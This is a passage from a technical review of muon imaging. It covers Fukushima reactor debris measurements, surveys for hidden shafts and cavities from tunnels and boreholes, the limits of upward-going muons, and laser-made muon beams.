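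For the bottom of the vessel, the methods gave 159 and 156 tonnes, compared with 35 tonnes of structures there before the accident. The close agreement makes the result look more precise than it is, because the second method originally gave 197 tonnes. The team then measured part of the containment's concrete wall at the same height and got 369 tonnes, whereas the drawings implied 292. They attributed the difference to poor knowledge of low-angle muons and scaled the 197 tonnes down by the same ratio. With errors of 50 to 60 tonnes, the increase of about 120 tonnes is only slightly more than two sigma. The evidence that fuel left the core is considerably stronger than the evidence that it stopped at the bottom of the vessel.

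### Unit 3

TEPCO used the small type of telescope again at Unit 3, counting muons from the first floor of the turbine building from May to 8 September 2017. TEPCO's *Locating Fuel Debris inside the Unit 3 Reactor* (2017) describes the analysis, which again subtracted the walls, floors and vessel shown in the drawings. The average density in the core was below 1 g/cm³, compared with about 3 g/cm³ for an intact core without water. This corresponds to about 30 tonnes, and TEPCO concluded that no large mass of fuel remained there.

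The analysis found about 90 tonnes in the bottom of the vessel, 55 more than before the accident. TEPCO said only that some debris might remain there. Its caution was justified, because the analysis also found about 120 tonnes in the upper part of the vessel, where the drawings show about 80 and there should be no fuel. That 40-tonne excess makes the 55-tonne excess at the bottom weak evidence of debris. TEPCO put the systematic error at 15 to 25 tonnes but warned that it might be several times larger, because the simulation left out the steel bars inside the concrete and anything workers had installed since the accident.

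The table compares the three KEK and TEPCO measurements. Its last row gives the measured weight and the weight in the drawings for a structure that the accident should not have affected.

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector position | Outdoors, at the north-west corner and north side | Outdoors, against the west wall | Turbine building, first floor |
| Exposure | February to September 2015 | March to September 2016 | May to September 2017 |
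| Fuel assemblies in the core before the accident | 160 t | 160 t | 160 t |
| Material found in the core | 22 t | 17 to 49 t | 30 t |
| Material found at the vessel bottom | 33 t, with an error of about 50 t | 156 to 159 t | 90 t |
| Known structure, measured and expected | 32 t and 72 t (above the core) | 369 t and 292 t (concrete wall) | 120 t and 80 t (above the core) |

### What robots and samples showed

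Robots later reached the space under the vessels, which the muon detectors could not image. In July 2017, while the Unit 3 telescope was still counting muons, a swimming robot filmed what appeared to be solidified fuel below the vessel. In January 2018, a camera on a long pole found part of a fuel assembly on the floor beneath the Unit 2 vessel, so the vessel must have a hole large enough for it to fall through. At Unit 1, underwater robots found thick deposits on the containment floor in 2022 and 2023. They also found that the lower part of the pedestal supporting the vessel had lost concrete, exposing the steel bars.

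These inspections agree with the muon images about the cores. At Unit 2 they also showed that more fuel had left the vessel than the muon weights might suggest. Fujii and colleagues found between 173 and 208 tonnes in the core and vessel bottom together, compared with 210 tonnes before the accident according to the drawings. The measured total has an error of about 60 tonnes, so a large amount of fuel could have escaped undetected by the telescope.

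TEPCO's Unit 3 report includes a combined estimate from July 2017, which drew on accident analysis as well as inspections. It placed most of Unit 1's fuel in the containment and divided the fuel in Units 2 and 3 between the vessel and the containment. More fuel had probably fallen out of the vessel in Unit 3 than in Unit 2.

In November 2024 TEPCO retrieved the first piece of debris, weighing about 0.7 g, from beneath the Unit 2 vessel, and in April 2025 retrieved a second small sample. The samples confirm that fuel material left the vessel, but they are too small to test estimates of fuel mass in tonnes. A direct test would require emptying a vessel and weighing its contents. TEPCO said in July 2025 that large-scale removal, starting with Unit 3, would not begin before the 2037 financial year.

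### The Los Alamos plan for scattering imaging

Soon after the accident, a group at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States proposed placing a large detector on each side of the reactor building for scattering imaging, which is especially sensitive to uranium. *Cosmic Ray Radiography of the Damaged Cores of the Fukushima Reactors* (2012) simulated muons crossing a reactor like Unit 1 and concluded that scattering would show the core in detail, while muography would give low contrast. This underestimated muography, which could answer the simpler question of whether the core was still there.

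IRID took up the plan for Unit 2, with Toshiba building the system and Los Alamos developing the software. Toshiba and IRID announced the system in March 2015 (*Cosmic-ray muon technology to be used to image debris*). It had two detectors, each 7 m square, with 6,720 gas-filled tubes in all. To test it, the engineers placed blocks of lead, concrete and polyethylene between the detectors to stand for fuel, walls and water. After about an hour, only the lead stood out. The system estimated that one lead block weighed 473 kg, but its true weight was 547 kg.

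IRID's simulations predicted that 90 days of counting at Fukushima would locate the edges of fuel in the core to within 30 to 40 cm, about three times as finely as muography had at Unit 1. Better software might have shortened the exposure. With 23 days of simulated data, the original method misidentified 45 percent of the debris-free volume as debris. A method adapted from medical imaging reduced this to 15 percent, almost as good as its result with three months of data.

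The scattering method also needed the drawings. Muons scattered so much in 10 m or more of concrete floor that the signals from fuel and steel differed by only about 10 percent. When the engineers subtracted the scattering expected from a building without fuel, the difference rose to about 50 percent.

IRID postponed the decision to install the system. By 2015 other evidence suggested that little fuel remained in the Unit 2 vessel, and IRID wanted to see the muography results and an inspection of the lower containment first. TEPCO then used the small 270 kg telescope at Unit 2 and another of the same type at Unit 3, and the two large detectors never took data at the plant. Scattering would have given a sharper image of the vessel, but it required space on both sides of a contaminated building. A pair of detectors above ground could not have imaged the containment floor either.

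### Comparing an image with the drawings

The Fukushima teams had drawings that gave the position and weight of every major wall, floor and vessel, so they could look for places where the muon count differed from what the drawings predicted. This made the measurement much more sensitive. In a raw image, the fuel's effect is mixed with that of many metres of concrete and steel, and the storage pool can look like a lump in the core. After subtracting the effect of the known structures, IRID could tell an empty core from one that contained only water.

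The last row of the table shows the limits of this approach. In all three units, the measured weight of a structure that should have matched the drawings was wrong by 26 to 56 percent. The causes included poor knowledge of low-angle muons and details missing from the simulations. The physicists could call these mismatches errors because they had good reason to believe the structures were unchanged. An inspector checking a declared site against its drawings could not assume this, because the inspector would be looking for real differences.

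Nagoya's comparison with Unit 5 avoided much of the problem, but few buildings have an identical counterpart. Another remedy is to view the structure from more directions. In 2023 CEA's group, whose gas telescopes had helped find the voids in the Great Pyramid, published a three-dimensional muon image of G2, a reactor at Marcoule in southern France that shut down in 1980. The group built the image from measurements at many positions and checked it against the reactor's drawings. In 2025 it published a paper in *PRX Energy* on using muon images to validate a known structure and detect anomalies in it.

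A three-dimensional image makes mismatches easier to interpret. An error in the assumed muon energies affects wide ranges of angle in every view, whereas a missing wall or an extra room should appear at the same place in the structure from each position. G2 was a favourable case because the reactor was shut down and stood on a site belonging to the group's own organisation. The group also had drawings for comparison and time to move telescopes around the reactor.

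## Finding tunnels, shafts and mine workings from below

An unreported hall does not appear on any drawing, unlike the parts of a reactor. The closest precedents for finding one are surveys in which physicists placed detectors in a tunnel or mine and looked for spaces above them that nobody had mapped, or whose maps had been forgotten.

### Hidden shafts above a railway tunnel

Victorian engineers often sank shafts along the line of a railway tunnel to dig from several points at once. They later left some shafts open for ventilation and sealed others, and many of the records have disappeared. In 1953 a forgotten shaft at Swinton, near Manchester, collapsed under several houses and killed people. Engineers usually look for hidden shafts by drilling through the tunnel lining, which can weaken it or release trapped groundwater.

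Thompson, Stowell and colleagues (2020), in *Muon tomography for railway tunnel imaging*, tested muon imaging at Alfreton Old Tunnel, a disused tunnel 770 m long in the English Midlands. Its three open shafts served as known targets, and there is no record of any hidden ones. The detector had six scintillator bars, with three square paddles 76 cm below them. Each of the 18 pairings of a bar with a paddle covered a different broad direction. The detector drew 50 watts from a battery and could run in the back of a van.

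The team moved the detector along the tunnel in steps of 10 m or less and counted for 20 or 30 minutes at each stop. The survey took 12 days, or about 100 hours of work. The excess of muons under the open shafts reached up to 10 sigma. Another excess appeared 80 m from one entrance, where the team knew of no shaft. Measurements 2.5 m apart showed that this excess was broader than those under the open shafts, perhaps because the sides of an old shaft had partly fallen in.

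According to the paper's abstract, the railway authorities later confirmed the void. In the main text, they only told the team, after seeing the result, that they already suspected a hidden void in that area. A parallel tunnel 28 m away also has a documented hidden shaft at a similar distance from its entrance. The team knew neither fact during the survey, so the agreement is good evidence of a shaft, but nobody has reported seeing it.

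In *Muon Tomography and its Application to Non-Invasive Tunnelling Investigations*, Thompson and Steer (2025) of Geoptic, a muon survey company, describe a closer survey of the same spot. They put the shaft's diameter at 3.5 m and the material left in it at the equivalent of 1 m of rock, with an error of 5 m. They conclude that the shaft is nearly empty, but an error that large also allows for several metres of fill. About 20 British tunnels have now had muon scans, typically at depths of 30 to 80 m and with 10 to 60 minutes of counting at each stop. Thompson and Steer do not say how many suspected shafts engineers later opened, or how many of those were real.

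Half an hour is enough to detect an open shaft because muons coming down the shaft pass through almost no rock. Under 50 m of standard rock, the vertical muon intensity is about a fortieth of its surface value, so an open shaft can raise the intensity 40-fold in the few directions that run up it. A hall 5 m high in the same rock would raise it by only about a quarter.

### Cavities under Naples

Mount Echia, a headland in Naples about 60 m high, consists of tuff, a light volcanic rock in which people have dug quarries, cisterns and tunnels since ancient times. For *Imaging of underground cavities with cosmic-ray muons from observations at Mt. Echia* (2017), Saracino, Amato and colleagues placed a scintillator tracker 1 m square beside an old cistern, under about 40 m of tuff. The tracker recorded 14 million events in 26 days. Known cavities about 4.5 m high became visible within hours, and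 the full data showed an excess of muons that matched no known cavity.

Cimmino, Baccani and colleagues (2019), in *3D Muography for the Search of Hidden Cavities*, added two more positions to locate this cavity and separate it from the others. The same tracker counted muons for 8 days at one position. At the other, a tracker 40 cm square, tilted towards the suspected cavity, counted for 50 days.

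In each image, the team marked the directions in which at least 1.5 times as many muons arrived as solid tuff would let through. It then added neighbouring directions with a somewhat weaker excess. A point in the hill counted as part of a cavity only if it lay in a marked direction from all three positions. The team estimated that solid rock would exceed the main threshold in at most 2.5 percent of directions. If errors in the three images were independent, a point in solid rock would exceed it in all three about once in 64,000 times. Solid rock would pass the looser threshold for neighbouring directions 16 percent of the time, so the edges of the cavity are less certain than its existence.

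The reconstruction showed a sloping cavity about 4 m wide, 3 to 4 m high and 7 m long. To estimate the error, the team simulated a spherical cavity 6 m across in roughly the same place. Its reconstruction extended about 1 m beyond the true edge, particularly upwards, because all three trackers were well below the cavity.

Cimmino and colleagues say they have proven that the cavity exists. Surveyors had already suspected a space there because debris they could not remove blocked the cavity below it. They found no way in from above or the sides, and ground-penetrating radar, which reached only about 3 m, did not detect the cavity. The three muon images make a void very likely, but nobody has checked its dimensions from inside.

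*Hidden chamber discovery in the underground Hellenistic necropolis of Neapolis by muography* (Tioukov, Morishima and colleagues, 2023) reports another previously unknown chamber elsewhere in Naples. The detectors counted muons for several weeks at a depth of 18 m, beneath a crowded district of the city.

At the Temperino mine in Tuscany, which operated from Etruscan times until 1973, unmapped cavities are a safety concern because tourists now visit the tunnels. Borselli, Beni and colleagues (2022), in *Three-dimensional muon imaging of cavities inside the Temperino mine (Italy)*, located cavities there by triangulating between detector positions and by a second method that needed only a single exposure.

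Cimmino and colleagues explain how a single exposure can give the distance to a cavity. Muons from a nearby cavity reach opposite edges of the detector at slightly different angles. A computer traces the muons back to planes at different distances and finds the plane on which the cavity's image is narrowest. For a tracker 40 cm wide, the difference in angle is about 2.3° for a cavity 10 m away but less than 0.5° for one 50 m away. The small tracker at Mount Echia could measure angles only to about 0.8°, so the method suits cavities close to the detector.

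### A blind test in a Canadian mine

The published case closest to a search for an undeclared hall comes from Ideon, a company that sells muon imaging systems to mines. Ideon's *Muon Tomography for High-Resolution Void Mapping* describes a test at the NORCAT Underground Centre in Sudbury, Ontario, a former mine where companies try out new equipment. Ideon installed detectors in the main entrance tunnel in February 2024 and collected data for three months without any geological information about the rock above.

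The data showed a long, narrow region of low density. Ideon compared it with hand-drawn maps of the old workings and found that it lined up with a tunnel about 2.5 m square that had once carried ore to the surface. Ideon mapped 100 m of this tunnel, about 35 m below ground, in a volume of more than 300,000 cubic metres. It puts the accuracy at about a metre.

The old maps are a useful independent check, but Ideon ran the test, judged the result and published it as a sales example. It gives no significance for the detection and does not say whether the image also contained anomalies that matched nothing on the maps. Nor does it give the depth of the detectors, which determines how hard the test was. In standard rock, detectors 50 m down would record about 12 percent more muons through a gap 2.5 m high, and detectors 100 m down about 6 percent more. The tunnel's length made it easier to find,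 because a weak excess along a 100 m line is easier to recognise than the same excess in one small patch.

### From muon counts to a three-dimensional image

To turn muon counts into a map like Ideon's, a computer divides the ground into blocks and gives each one a trial density. For every direction in which a detector counted muons, it calculates the length of the path through each block. It multiplies each length by the block's density and adds up the results to get the opacity, from which it predicts a muon count. It then adjusts the densities and recalculates the counts until they match the measured ones to within chance variation.

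Many programs convert the counts to opacities first and then solve

Lρ = X

Here X is the list of measured opacities, ρ is the list of unknown densities, and L is a table of the path lengths through each block.

Many density maps can fit the same muon counts. Suppose a line of sight crosses two blocks, each 10 m thick, and the measured opacity is 3,900 g/cm². Solid rock with a density of 2.6 g/cm³ would give 5,200 g/cm², so a quarter of the mass is missing. One block could be solid and the other half empty, or both could have a density of 1.95 g/cm³. A second detector with a line of sight through only one of the blocks would distinguish these cases.

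Surveys rarely have enough lines of sight to determine the density of every block. A volume 100 m square and 50 m high contains 4,000 blocks 5 m across, but three detectors with 300 useful directions each provide only 900 measurements. Programs make up for the missing information with constraints, which may rule out negative densities, fix the ground surface from a survey, or require neighbouring blocks to have similar densities. Gravity measurements can also help, because they depend on mass in a different way.

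Each constraint is an assumption about the ground and can be wrong. Requiring neighbouring blocks to have similar densities suits gradual changes in rock but blurs the walls of a chamber, so Cimmino and colleagues looked for places where sharp-edged excesses from three positions overlapped instead of solving for the density of every block.

Physicists can test the calculation on something they already know, such as the shape of the ground. In *3D Cosmic Ray Muon Tomography from an Underground Tunnel* (2017), Guardincerri, Rowe and colleagues measured muons at four positions in a tunnel beneath Los Alamos, New Mexico, and calculated the height of the surface above. The calculated height matched a laser survey to within 4 m, the resolution of their model, over much of the volume. A 4 m error in the surface has the same effect on the muon count as 4 m of missing rock, though the experiment did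 not look for a hidden void.

*Three-dimensional density and air-rock interface reconstruction with muography* describes a newer way to adjust the densities. The program starts with a map from a standard method and changes every block at random, by up to 20 percent of the average density around that block. If the new map fits the measurements better, the program keeps it. It occasionally keeps a worse one too, to avoid getting stuck on the first map that fits fairly well. After many rounds, it averages the maps it has kept.

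The team tested the program on two months of simulated data from five detectors. The simulated rock contained three cubes 25 m across, 50 m above the detectors: one of lead, one of copper ore and one of air. The standard method found all three cubes but also produced a large false dense region beneath the lead. The new program made this region much smaller. At the highest density threshold, which only the lead cube exceeded, 42 percent of the blocks that the standard method classed as dense were part of that cube, compared with 100 percent for the new program. These percentages account for false detections but not missed ones.

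The same team then placed one detector at three positions in the TianQin research tunnel in southern China, about 100 m beneath a mountain, for one to two weeks each, and found no unexpected void. The team also calculated the height of the surface, assuming uniform rock density. Its results differed from a laser survey by 5 m on average, which it attributes mainly to uneven rock. A hall 5 m high would change the opacity by a similar amount. The paper gives no minimum size for a detectable void, so this negative result excludes much less than Alvarez's did.

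Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Nuisance-Aware Muon Tomography*, offer another way to deal with unwanted influences on the data (nuisances). Their method uses muon scattering to image small objects between two sets of trackers, so it cannot be used directly from a tunnel, and they have tested it only in simulations. It first records muons with no object in place, to measure the instrument's own errors. It then averages over the momenta that each muon could have had, instead of assuming one value. It also discourages small density changes between blocks but still allows sharp edges. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the method scored 0.97 at finding an air void in concrete, compared with 0.89 for the best older method.

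In a tunnel survey, the density of the rock, the height of the ground and the weight of buildings also affect the muon count. A program could vary each of these within plausible limits and check whether the data still indicate a void. Physicists can calibrate a detector under the open sky, but this is only a partial substitute for measuring the same hill without the void, which they cannot do.

### Terrain, buildings and water that resemble voids

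The survey at Alfreton produced several excesses that were not caused by shafts. The team had measured the height of the ground only along a line directly above the tunnel, but the detector also recorded muons from the sides. The count was higher than expected in two stretches, 50 m and 100 m long. In the longer stretch, the excess was spread over all directions, so the team concluded that the cause was broader than a shaft, such as ground to the side that was lower or less dense than assumed. Replacing a faulty cable halfway along the tunnel caused another sudden change in the count.

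Thompson and colleagues corrected for the terrain by estimating the ground height from the muon counts themselves, averaged over about 20 m. A shaft 5 m wide has little effect on this average, so it remains visible after the correction. A hall 40 m long would change the average, and the correction could treat the hall as lower ground and remove it.

Buildings absorb muons, so they have the opposite effect to voids. At Mount Echia, Saracino and colleagues first assumed a rock density of 1.4 g/cm³ but obtained 1.71 from their data, using the directions with the fewest muons, which they assumed contained no cavities. Dry tuff in the area has a density of only 1.0 to 1.2, but the rock was damp and the terrain model left out the buildings on top, so their mass was counted as part of the rock. The team calculated that a 20 percent density error could create false variations of up to 4 percent across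 the image, enough to hide a void 1.5 m high in 50 m of rock.

Water can also distort a survey's results, because it is lighter than rock and its level changes. Seo, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *From Tunnel Overburden Reconstruction to Tidal Measurements via atmospheric muons*, counted muons for 31.6 days in a Korean road tunnel under the sea. The count fell by 1.7 percent for every metre that the tide rose. A tide 4 m below average would therefore raise the count by about 7 percent, as much as removing 1.5 m of rock would. The team could account for this because a nearby tide gauge recorded the water level. Khaw and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Non-Invasive Sediment Monitoring Using Muography*, made similar measurements in a road tunnel under Shanghai's Huangpu River and also scanned along the tunnel to map the thickness of the material above it.

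Some bodies of water are hard to detect with muons. At Hefei in China, a gas detector 40 cm square, tilted towards a river, counted muons for 300 hours in a subway tunnel 18 m underground. According to *A mobile high spatial-resolution Muography instrument based on large-area Micromegas detectors*, the river had no significant effect on the image, probably because the water was too close in density to the surrounding soil. In rock the contrast would be greater, but a flooded hall 5 m high would still remove only as much mass as an empty hall 3.1 m high.

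A quick survey can at least roughly map the ground above. Seo and colleagues' earlier detector travelled in the boot of a car through 47 Korean tunnels at about 55 km/h and measured overburdens of roughly 3 to 150 m. Under thicker ground, natural gamma rays masked the muons. At 55 km/h, the car would pass under a shaft 5 m wide in a third of a second, too briefly to detect more than a few muons.

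### Detectors that fit in a borehole

If no tunnel or mine runs beneath the target, engineers can lower a narrow detector down a borehole. Arratia, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *A borehole muon detector with SiPM-on-tile technology*, list designs going back to 1981, most of them between 80 and 250 mm in diameter. Their own detector is 140 cm long and 80 mm in diameter, so it fits a standard size of exploration borehole. Its 64 scintillator tiles, each 5 cm square, form a four-sided column 90 cm long.

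In simulations, the detector measured a muon's angle from the vertical to within 1.5 to 4° over most of its range. At 50 m, that is an error of 1.3 to 3.5 m. It measures compass direction less precisely, although detectors rotated relative to one another could improve this. It covers angles from 5 to 60° off the vertical, so it would miss a small void directly above the hole. Laboratory tests covered only a single tile, and the figures for the whole detector are predictions.

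The borehole detector's small size greatly increases the exposure time. If its tiles are treated as a box 5 cm square and 80 cm tall, they present a target of roughly 220 cm² to a muon arriving 30° from the vertical. A tracker 1 m square lying flat presents about 8,700 cm². The borehole detector would therefore need about 40 times as long to record the same number of muons from that direction. Matching an 8-day exposure like the one at Mount Echia would take most of a year.

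The data from Mount Echia show part of that penalty. The 1 m square tracker recorded 5 million events in 8 days, while the 40 cm square tracker needed 50 days. The ratio of these times, about 6, happens to match the ratio of the trackers' areas, although the trackers also differed in position and tilt. Engineers can recover some of the lost time by stacking several borehole detectors in the same hole or drilling more holes.

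### Searching from a moving tunnelling machine

Most surveys from below keep each detector still, but a group at Lanzhou University has mounted two on a tunnelling machine to find cavities and pipes before they cause a collapse. *Muon absorption imaging for the density structure of metro tunnel* describes an earlier survey that mapped the density of the ground above part of the Shenzhen metro by counting muons at 22 points in a tunnel. The Lanzhou group had much less time at each point. Ye (2026) reports in *捕捉宇宙缪子 为地下工程装上“透视眼”* (*China Science Daily*) that the machine on Shenzhen's Line 25 advanced 1.5 m every three to four hours and added a ring of concrete lining each time.

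The slides by Cai, Su and colleagues (2026) for *Application of Muography in Geological Monitoring During Shield Tunneling* describe two detectors, each weighing about 100 kg and with planes 50 cm square. One was about 4.5 m from the cutting head and the other about 15 m from the first, tilted at 20° and 30°. For each ring of the tunnel lining, the group treated all the recorded muons as though the detector had stayed where the machine stopped to assemble the ring. This causes a small error in position but gives each ring enough muons to be useful. The machine's movement also provides many viewpoints, so lines of sight from successive rings cross in the ground above and ahead.

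The machine covered 492 rings, or 737 m, in the first 120 days and 978 rings over the full year. In a conference abstract, Cai, Tian and colleagues (2026) report a cavity of 27.6 cubic metres about 3.5 m above the tunnel, where several utility pipes meet. Workers opened a manhole and found that the cavity's position closely matched the muon image. This is a better check than at Alfreton or Mount Echia, where nobody has entered the suspected void. However, the pipe junction was marked on the site drawings, so the result is weaker evidence that the method can find unknown voids.

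The image also showed the cavity region with a density typical of soil rather than empty space (1.73 to 1.76 g/cm³, according to the slides). The calculation may have spread the missing mass over too many blocks, or the region may have contained soil and pipes as well as air.

Accuracy for the other pipes depended on their size. A stormwater pipe 2.2 m in diameter appeared 2.46 m wide and 2.3 m above the tunnel, whereas the drawings place it 2.59 m above. A sewage pipe no more than 0.8 m across appeared about 7 m wide and about 1 m too low. The group says its system could detect cavities as small as 1 cubic metre, but it based this figure on statistical tests of resampled data, not on finding such a cavity. The blurred image of the sewage pipe suggests that the system could not determine the shape of a cavity that small.

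Tall buildings above the route were a major source of error because plans often did not give their exact heights. A wrong height changes the expected muon count and can create a false anomaly underground. The group therefore estimated each building's height and density from muon counts at many positions along the tunnel, then subtracted its effect. This correction works best when cavities are close to the tunnel, because they shift quickly across the image as the machine advances. A deep basement shifts almost as slowly as the building above it, so the group could mistake its effect for that of a lighter building.

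Ye reports that the results appeared in the journal *Tunnelling and Underground Space Technology*, and the slides cite the group's paper as *Dynamic Monitoring-While-Tunneling via Muography*. The results depended on the tunnel being shallow, typically about 10 m deep. About ten times as many muons get through 10 m of soil as through 50 m of rock, so a few hours of counting at each ring would reveal much less in a deeper tunnel.

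## Imaging without a detector beneath the target

The surveys of tunnels and mines all needed a detector lower than the target. Many sites have no tunnel underneath, and drilling a borehole is expensive and needs the owner's consent. Physicists have instead tried using a detector on the surface to record the few muons that travel upwards, or replacing cosmic rays with an artificial muon beam.

### Sandia's study of upward-going muons

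Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, began studying the first idea in about 2014. Bonal, Preston and colleagues (2014) claimed in a conference abstract, *Imaging the Subsurface with Upgoing Muons*, that enough muons travel upwards to detect a target "within a few months". They did not give the number of upward muons, the size of the detector, or the size and depth of the target, so readers cannot check the claim from the abstract alone.

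None of the images the team later described came from upward muons. Sandia National Laboratories' *Underground Imaging Using Muons*, a newsletter item of August 2015, lists three early experiments. In one, the team imaged a book and a tungsten sphere inside a lead box in 24 hours, with a detector on each side. In another, they compared rock samples of different densities. The third was the closest to a real search, but its detector was in a tunnel at the Nevada nuclear test site, aimed up at a vertical shaft. *Imaging a vertical shaft from a tunnel using muons* (Bonal, 2015) presented this work at a conference a year after the original claim.

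In 2016 the surface detector was still a plan. *Underground Imaging with Muons*, a poster by Bonal, Preston and colleagues (2016), called it a "vision" and listed its feasibility as still to be determined. The team also had yet to work out how the counting time would depend on the target's size and density. That November, Sandia published a report on the project, *Using Muons to Image the Subsurface*, by Bonal, Cashion and colleagues. Its abstract describes muon imaging in general terms and does not mention upward-going muons or repeat the claim about a few months.

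The team did patent the idea. *Muon detectors, systems and methods* (Bonal, Preston and colleagues, 2021) describes a stack of gas-filled tubes that records a muon's track, with a sheet of scintillator at each end. The sheet that flashes first shows which way the muon was going. The patent covers imaging with such a detector above the target and nothing below it, and one suggested use is finding "hidden" rooms during treaty inspections. According to the patent, the muon flux from below is very low and counting would take much longer than with downward muons. Its only muon image is the one of the lead box.

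### Muons made by neutrinos

The patent lists three kinds of upward muons: those produced when neutrinos interact in the Earth, those that scatter back out of the ground, and "grazing" muons that pass through a thin slice of the Earth's curved surface. The three kinds differ greatly in number and in how much rock they have crossed.

Only neutrinos produce muons that come up steeply from deep underground. Neutrinos pass through the Earth almost unhindered, but very occasionally one hits a nucleus in the rock and creates a muon. Super-Kamiokande, a huge neutrino detector under a Japanese mountain, measured the flux of these muons. *Atmospheric neutrino results from Super-Kamiokande and Kamiokande* gives it as 1.75 × 10⁻¹³ muons per square centimetre per second per steradian. The smaller Kamiokande detector had recorded 372 such muons in 2,456 days. In *Measurement of the flux and zenith-angle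 distribution of upward through-going muons*, Hatakeyama used them to calculate a flux about 11 percent higher.

For a detector of 1 m² lying flat on the ground, adding up all upward directions multiplies this flux by π. A year has 3.16 × 10⁷ seconds, so the yearly count is

N = 1.75 × 10⁻¹³ × 10,000 × π × 3.16 × 10⁷ ≈ 0.17

The detector would record one muon every six years. It would also detect some slower muons that Kamiokande's threshold of 1.6 GeV excluded, but these can cross only about 3 m of rock, so they must have started just below the surface.

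Over the same year, more than 3 billion muons would cross the detector from above. The neutrino muons could be identified only if the detector got the direction wrong for fewer than one muon in 20 billion. A Moscow experiment described below reduced its error rate to about one in 100 million by combining two independent methods. At that rate, about 30 downward muons a year would be recorded as upward ones.

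A larger detector would count more muons but would still not reveal a hall. In solid rock, neutrinos create new muons at the same rate as older ones stop, so the number travelling upwards stays constant. An empty hall contains almost no matter for neutrinos to hit or to stop muons. The muons that enter through its floor therefore leave through its ceiling, and their number is very nearly the same as it would be in solid rock. A detector bigger than a football pitch could collect 1,600 neutrino muons in a year, as many as Alvarez's team had in a typical square of their image of Khafre's pyramid, but the count would provide no information about the ground beneath it.

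### Muons that scatter or graze the surface

Far more muons arrive from just below the horizontal. These are albedo muons, ordinary cosmic-ray muons that the ground has scattered upwards. In *Results of measurements of the flux of albedo muons*, Khokhlov, Barbashina and colleagues (2017) report counting them in Moscow with detector panels of about 9 m² at either end of a water tank. In about 30,000 hours, they determined the direction of 5.46 million near-horizontal muons above 7 GeV, of which 5,717, or about one in a thousand, came from 1 to 5° below the horizontal. Given the size and spacing of the panels, that count implies an intensity of very roughly 0.003 muons per square centimetre per steradian per day.

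The physicists who measured upward muons at La Soufrière and Etna also tested a telescope in flat country, on the third floor of a university building in Rennes. *Effects of upward-going cosmic muons on density radiography of volcanoes* reports that it recorded about 0.3 upward muons per square centimetre per steradian per day, all within 3° of the horizontal. The physicists considered even this small flux questionable, because the telescope could measure angles only to within 1.6° and some of these muons may have come from just above the horizon.

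The table gives the three measurements as yearly counts for a 1 m² detector. The detector lies flat for the neutrino muons and stands upright, facing one way, for the others.

| Upward muons | Intensity (per cm² per steradian per day) | Count in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Made by neutrinos, from all directions below | 0.000000015 | 0.17 |
| Scattered, above 7 GeV, 1 to 5° below the horizontal | about 0.003 | about 1,500 |
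| All energies, up to 3° below the horizontal | 0.3 or less | up to about 110,000 |

A count of 110,000 would be plenty for an image, which may be why the idea looked feasible, but these muons have never been deep underground. Suppose a muon enters flat ground at 5° below the horizontal, travels through 40 m of rock and comes out at 5° above it. Even if it made the whole turn at its lowest point, it would reach a depth of less than 2 m. To reach a hall 20 m down at that angle, it would have to cross 230 m of rock on the way down and as much again on the way up. That takes over 300 GeV, and rock deflects such energetic muons by a degree or so at most. A muon coming straight down could reach the hall with much less energy, but it would then have to reverse direction.

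The Moscow data also suggest that the number of these muons depends on the shape of the surface. More came from the direction of the Moscow River valley, where the ground falls away, and fewer from the direction of a hill.

Grazing muons stay even closer to the surface. A few kilometres of rock stops practically all muons, and over that distance the Earth's surface is nearly flat. A straight path that enters smooth ground and leaves it 3 km away is never more than 18 cm deep. On a high mountain, muons can arrive from up to 1 or 2° below the horizontal, but these have crossed only air.

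The claim that this method can detect a buried hall within a few months is therefore almost certainly wrong. The muons common enough to count in months pass only through the top few metres of ground, and those that come from deeper are too rare and are unaffected by a void. The method might detect something a metre or two down, where ground-penetrating radar would usually be much quicker.

### What DARPA asked for

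An artificial beam would solve a different problem, the scarcity of natural muons. Accelerators that can make energetic muons are typically hundreds of metres to kilometres long. In July 2022 the US military's research agency, DARPA, announced the Muons for Science and Security (MuS2) program to develop a compact source. DARPA said one purpose was to look "deep underground to locate chambers and tunnels", which it hoped to find "hundreds of meters underground" (quoted in The Sociable, 2022).

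ExecutiveGov reported that DARPA wanted the program first to produce 10 GeV particles from an accelerator tens of centimetres long, and then to find a way to scale this up to muons above 100 GeV. On its *MuS2* page, DARPA sets a target of 1 million to 100 million muons with energies of 10 to 100 GeV. It allows two 24-month phases and asks for a clear path to a transportable design.

The energy determines how much rock a muon can cross. The ranges below come from the Particle Data Group's tables for standard rock.

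| Muon energy | Average range in standard rock |
|---|---|
| 1 GeV | 2 m |
| 10 GeV | 19 m |
| 100 GeV | 155 m |

A 10 GeV beam would therefore stop well short of a hall 50 m down, even if aimed straight at it. Only the program's second step would produce muons that could pass through such a hall and reach a detector.

### What laser-made beams have achieved

The compact sources use laser wakefield acceleration. A very short, intense laser pulse passes through a gas and leaves a wave of electric charge behind it, and electrons riding this wave gain energy about a thousand times as quickly as in a conventional accelerator. The electrons then hit a block of tungsten or lead, where they give off gamma rays. Some gamma rays turn into pairs of muons near atomic nuclei, and others create pions that decay into muons. A muon made this way cannot have more energy than the electron that produced it.

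Groups in Shanghai and Berkeley confirmed in 2025 that lasers could produce muons, using electrons of up to 1.5 and 8 GeV respectively. The first images followed in 2026. *Single-Shot High-Energy Muon and Particle Radiography* (Zhu, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a DARPA-funded experiment at Colorado State University with physicists from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and elsewhere. The team accelerated electrons to between 1 and 10 GeV in a 30 cm gas jet. To show that the beam contained muons, they measured how long particles took to decay in a block of scintillator and found a lifetime of 2.3 ± 0.3 microseconds, which matches the muon's known lifetime of 2.2 microseconds.

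To make the image, the physicists stacked ten small scintillators in a truck parked outside the laboratory, about 15 m from the source. They placed 60 cm of lead and 15 cm of plastic in front of two of the scintillators. The signal in those two dropped clearly, even in a single laser shot. The lead has about the same opacity as 2.6 m of standard rock.

Zhu and colleagues calculate that their best shots sent about 50 muons through each square centimetre at the lead, as many as cosmic rays deliver near the horizon in more than eight hours. Cosmic rays from overhead deliver that many in under an hour. Near-horizontal cosmic-ray muons are also much more energetic than those from this source. At KEK, more than half of the muons closest to the horizontal could cross 9.5 m of iron, a thickness that would stop every muon from this source.

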